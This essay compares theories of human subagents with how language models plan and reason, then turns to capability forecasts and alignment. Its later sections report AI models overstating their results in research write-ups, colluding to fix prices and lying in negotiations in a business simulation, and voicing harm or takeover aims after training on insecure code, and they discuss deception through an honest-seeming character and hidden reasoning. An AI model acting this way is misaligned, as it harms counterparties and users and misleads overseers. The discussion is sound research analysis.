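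The strong version of the thesis is hard to accept because the essayist argues mainly from introspection and admits to knowing very little about the relevant fields. If it were true, it would strongly support catubc's argument, because human writing contains a vast number of examples of people planning in socially approved ways, and a model that learned to continue that writing would have learned most of what planning is. But if Byrnes is right, a model could learn every fact about cakes and deliveries and still lack whatever makes ordering a cake for next Friday seem worthwhile.

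### Needs that outlast a conversation

Human subagents have persistent needs. A subprogram that tracks hunger keeps running while the person thinks about something else, and interrupts when the value it tracks drops too far. Subagents also carry memories. Sotala traces many subagents to networks of memory that the rest of the mind has not integrated, with effects ranging from mild ones like everyday procrastination to severe ones like post-traumatic stress disorder. For example, a humiliation at school can affect how someone behaves in meetings thirty years later.

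The characters an LLM writes are very different. A model can play a clerk who holds a grudge for twenty pages, but the clerk is gone when a new conversation starts without that text. Developers can train a model to return to the same persona, or they can give it notes to read, but the notes don't give the character any needs.

Perhaps subagents should be compared with the circuits inside the network instead of with characters. The circuits last as long as the weights do, and some may be specialised enough to count as parts. But by Kulveit's description, a subagent has to track a variable and counteract any drift, and nothing in an LLM can detect drift between requests, because the model isn't running. The analogy fails mainly for this reason, which has to do with how people use the models as well as with the models themselves.

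### Several voices in one chain of reasoning

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, write that a "community conversation" inside a reasoning model causally accounts for its advantage on hard problems. Their essay contains no new experiment. The finding comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas also worked on, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

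Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary instruction-tuned models, then used another LLM to analyze the written reasoning. Even after controlling for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely to include a question followed by an answer than that of DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary counterpart, and about 21 points more likely to include a shift in perspective. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire, the analysis identified seven perspectives in its reasoning, including one that repeatedly objected to words that added new ideas.

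It is hard to know what the judge was counting. The researchers tested it on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed, and its estimates of the number of speakers correlated well with the true counts (0.86). But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test can't show how often the judge would find several people in the notes of one person arguing with themselves, which is the mistake that matters most here.

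The researchers also intervened directly on a smaller model. They found an internal feature that becomes active on words like "Oh!" in conversation, and varied its strength while the model played Countdown, a game of using arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, for example, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

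This is good evidence that something linked to conversational surprise helps the model reason, but weaker evidence for a society. Strengthening the feature also made the model check its results almost six more times per problem, and a solitary thinker who checked more often would benefit in the same way. Using a statistical model, the researchers attribute only part of the gain to checking and similar habits, but the remainder is whatever their measures of those habits missed.

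In another experiment, the researchers trained a small model on Countdown, rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%. It also began to question and contradict itself more, without being rewarded for it, and by step 120 it was writing "we". Models that had first practised on dialogues improved faster than models that had practised on monologues about the same problems, scoring about 38% after 40 steps compared with 28%.

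So the pattern is real, and training for correct answers can bring it out. But the experiments don't establish the claim by Evans and colleagues that it causally accounts for the large models' advantage, because the interventions used much smaller models on a narrow set of tasks. Kim and colleagues take no side on whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's imitation of such a discussion.

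The voices fit Sotala's account of deliberate reasoning better than his account of inner conflict. Each contribution goes into a shared text, where later steps can use or reject it, much as results pass through working memory. But all the voices in a Countdown game work toward the same number, while the person cleaning the oven has parts with different goals that persist from one day to the next.

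## What follows for forecasts of AI capabilities and for alignment?

If people's minds contain small predictors alongside parts with lasting needs, an LLM might share one component of human agency and lack the others. Catubc didn't ask what this would mean for AI, but Sotala came closer to asking it in an exchange with Steven Byrnes, in the comments on Byrnes's *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

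Byrnes held that people imitate each other because past rewards have made them want to, whereas an LLM trained only on text imitates that text without wanting anything. Sotala replied that prediction and desire get mixed up in people, who sometimes act out a prediction of something they don't want. Under extreme stress, police officers sometimes shoot a suspect who has already surrendered, because they have fixed on the scenario in which they have to shoot. Drivers steer into the obstacle they are staring at. Sotala thought this also explained some of the power of therapy. Someone who decides that they were never lazy and only lacked the right tools will predict different behaviour from themselves, and may then behave differently.

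Sotala concluded only that the brain does some LLM-like prediction, alongside a system of desires and mechanisms that favour some predictions over others. Byrnes answered that safety depends on the whole algorithm, so it isn't very helpful to ask whether an AI has a particular component. He worried that someone would read arguments that LLMs are fairly safe, try to make LLMs more powerful by adding open-ended reinforcement learning in the real world, and never check whether the arguments still applied. That is a good objection, and it applies to forecasts too, because knowing that an AI has one component doesn't show how hard the rest will be to build.

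### How much was left to add?

If much of human agency comes from prediction, developers might get capable agents with modest additions to LLMs. This forecast is inferred from catubc's claim and isn't part of it, but it has been fairly accurate so far.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives the estimates as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. That is a 1,440-fold increase, or a doubling every four to five months. By December 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

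But succeeding half the time is a low standard. Suppose a model with a 12-hour horizon is equally likely to fail in each minute of work. Its chance of finishing a task of *t* hours is then 2^(−t/12), which is 80% for tasks of just under four hours and 99% for tasks of about ten minutes. Real failures are less regular, but the tasks an agent can complete reliably are still much shorter than those it can complete half the time.

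It is harder to say whether the additions were modest. Besides tools and memory, developers added reinforcement learning, which can produce skilled behaviour by itself. In 2017, networks trained this way learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without copying human games.

The implications depend partly on whether later training teaches a model new abilities or mostly brings out those it gained from predicting text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, cite evidence on both sides in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). LLMs struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their original training text, which suggests that later training adds little. But small models that practised on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch. The three researchers expect later training to teach models more as developers spend more on it. If so, learning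 to predict text would explain a shrinking share of what agents can do.

### Sotala's doubts in 2025

In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, Sotala argued that LLMs would not reach human-level general intelligence without new ideas. The post suggests that an agent might also need what Sotala calls "actually looking at the problem". Sotala does not reply to catubc or revise the 2022 argument in it.

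When Sotala was planning a story with Claude about two federal agents investigating a haunted hospital, Claude suggested that the agents pose as health inspectors, although they had the legal authority to walk in. When Sotala pointed this out, Claude said it had got caught up in undercover tropes. Sotala makes similar mistakes, and once started to think of passing the time during a power cut with a video game, but noticed the problem before finishing the thought. *4 Scenarios & 2 Modifiers*, a forecasting post from October 2025 that uses Sotala's examples, calls such mistakes by LLMs "sleepwalking". It acknowledges that people also confuse their current situation with old patterns, but suggests that LLMs may have only the patterns.

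Like catubc's view, this one holds that people and LLMs share a habit of completing patterns. It adds that the rest of agency depends on being able to interrupt that habit.

Sotala was originally about 70% confident that reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, wouldn't change the overall picture, but lowered this to at most 30% after a discussion in the comments. One reader had tried the sliding-tile puzzle under roughly the conditions an LLM faces, with text only and no copying or pasting. The reader lost track of pieces, confused the current position with the target and backtracked several times before reaching the 15-move answer. A person would normally delete such mistakes without mentioning them. If most writers do the same, the text that LLMs learn from contains few examples of people catching their own small errors, and training on long reasoning could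 supply some of what is missing. When the reader gave o3 the puzzle, the model wrote a search program and solved it.

Sotala also said that future success on these particular tasks would not count as evidence, because labs could train models on them. This precaution is fair, but it means only unfamiliar problems can test the claim. Sotala expected models to keep improving in areas where software can check the answers, but to produce few novel results. This was wrong about mathematics, where AI systems solved several famous open problems in 2026. In a post in *Kaj's shortform feed*, Sotala also recalls guessing about ten years earlier that abstract mathematics would take AI especially long to master, and considers that guess falsified.

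### Research as a harder test

Research on AI itself is a better test of Sotala's remaining doubt, because finding a promising idea is hard to reduce to a question with a checkable answer. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

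AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a different test, from 2026. Researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The papers' authors graded the results and rejected both.

Two papers are a small sample, and models are improving quickly. Still, the results are some evidence against the view that modest additions will be enough, since these agents already had tools, time and plenty of computing power.

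Such systems could still be dangerous even if they were weak at research. Sotala argues in the same shortform feed that an AI with roughly the profile of an LLM could become very powerful in some areas while staying far below people in others. Sotala would therefore focus more on which abilities make a system dangerous than on when it will match people at everything.

### The assistant as a character

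Agents that solve problems have to choose some of their own sub-goals, and *Agency in Humans and AI* points out that this makes them risky as well as useful. It therefore matters what determines an LLM agent's goals. Marks and colleagues answer this with their persona selection model, which builds on the simulator view. It holds that later training refines the Assistant, one of the many characters an LLM can produce. Chatbot users mostly interact with this character, so its traits should predict what the chatbot will do.

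One simplified way to put this is to treat each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) P(c)

Here *c* is a possible character, *x* is the prompt and *y* is the response that training rewards. P(c) is the probability the LLM gave that character before the example, and P(y | x, c) is the probability that the character would respond to *x* with *y*.

Suppose an LLM starts with a 95% probability that the Assistant is conscientious and 5% that it is malicious (the numbers are only illustrative). A malicious programmer would slip a security flaw into someone's code 60% of the time, and a conscientious one 2% of the time. After one example of flawed code, the probability of malice rises to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.019), or about 61%. If the user had asked for insecure code, for a class on security, say, both characters would have written it, and the probability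 would have stayed near 5%.

When researchers trained an LLM to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. This broad change did not appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

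Training an LLM on statements about a character can have the same effect as training it on examples of the character's behaviour. In one experiment, researchers trained an LLM on many rewordings of the statement "Pangolin responds in German", where Pangolin was the name of an assistant. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had given it no examples of Pangolin doing so.

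The most direct evidence is an internal feature that researchers found in GPT-4o, which strongly controlled the shift from training on bad examples to behaving badly in general. Strengthening or weakening the feature changed the model's behaviour. It was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the model seems to have reused something it had learned from writing about people.

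This supports a version of catubc's idea. Predicting human text seems to give a model human-like traits that affect what it later does as well as what it says about itself. But the Assistant's resemblance to the people in the training text doesn't show that the network produces those traits the way a brain does.

Marks and colleagues also draw on the theory to argue for adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data. When later training has just begun, some assistants talk about taking over the world to make paperclips. Developers are unlikely to have rewarded this goal, but it is common in stories about dangerous AI. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, adding more descriptions of well-behaved AI to the original training text made the finished assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved AI made it behave worse.

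### Where the character may not be enough

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much the theory explains. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect and then that it was correct. Their best guess is that the LLM was trying and failing to portray a consistent character. That may be right, but a theory is hard to refute if human-like behaviour counts as support and strange behaviour is explained as a failure to portray the character. Marks and colleagues say that dialogue would count against the theory if it served some purpose other than portraying the character, as when a novelist hides coded messages in a character's speech.

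An experiment with a coin toss shows that the finished model does more than predict text. In an unfinished message, a user says that heads means a harmless probability problem and tails means a plan to poison a city's water, then tosses the coin. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's message, so it wasn't speaking as the Assistant. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Over many variations of the experiment, the version without later training usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

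The LLM may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's preferences may have carried over into the LLM's predictions about everyone else. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment shows which explanation is right. If the LLM has its own preferences, understanding the Assistant would not be enough to predict what the system does.

A system could even deceive people without containing a dishonest character. Suppose developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a well-informed character who lies. But whenever the Olympics come up, it could instead play an honest character whose knowledge ends in 2020. That character would mislead the user while telling the truth, so checking whether the characters were honest would not reveal the deception.

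### Plans that people can read

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made a more optimistic argument in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). They considered agents that keep their beliefs, goals and plans as ordinary sentences and use an LLM to reason about them. Developers can tell such an agent what they want in words, without devising a numerical reward that it might satisfy in an unintended way. They can also read its plan and object before it acts.

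This argument's weakness is that the written plan might leave out the thinking that matters, and by late 2026 models were increasingly solving hard problems without visible reasoning. The persona selection model doesn't settle whether reasoning will stay readable. If an LLM treats its written reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts, the text should remain recognisably human, but it might instead treat the text only as a way of working out what the Assistant will say.

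Catubc's essay suggests another problem, which is that a readable explanation can be sincere but wrong. The proposal is still useful for long tasks, because an agent that works for days with fixed weights has to write down what it needs to remember, and people can check those notes even if each step of its thinking is hidden.

### Price-fixing in a simulated business

Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business and maximise its profits. It colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. This behaviour could come from the character the model was playing, or from a more general habit of pursuing whatever score it is given.

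The helpful, honest Assistant that developers aim for would not fix prices. But human writing contains many ruthless traders, and an instruction to maximise profits might lead a model to act like one. People also fix prices, for familiar reasons, so the persona selection model can explain the behaviour about as easily as the pursuit of a score can.

In other cases, the training reward could matter more than any character. If developers reward a chatbot for keeping users engaged, it could learn to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention, even though none of the characters has that aim. Marks and colleagues expect such a goal to be easy to predict from the training, and think it might not carry over to very different situations.

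Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by giving the same model unscored tasks. An unscrupulous character should also cut corners when helping someone with a tax return, whereas a habit of chasing scores should mostly disappear.

### Would a divided mind be safer?

In a short December 2023 note on AI takeover, Sotala considered a more hopeful possibility. If a complex mind always has conflicting subagents, an AI might be too divided to pursue a dangerous goal for long.

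Sotala took the idea seriously but thought that much human inconsistency has a social cause. A person whose community punishes some trait may learn to suppress it while still wanting to express it, which looks like two subagents in conflict. An AI trained for a single goal might have no reason to develop such conflicts, but one trained like ChatGPT might have almost as many as a person, because it has to give answers that a typical liberal Westerner would accept, even when they contradict each other.

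The hopeful view also had some support. Evolution needed a lot of trial and error to produce brains that work coherently, so developers might find it hard to make a very complex AI coherent. Sotala doubted a reader's suggestion that enough training could merge an AI's subagents into one. The part that thinks about nanotechnology might overlap with the part that thinks about other people, but they would still be different parts. Sotala did think training could stop them from having openly contradictory goals.

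That may be enough to make a system dangerous, since its different parts can still carry out a harmful plan together if none of them opposes it.
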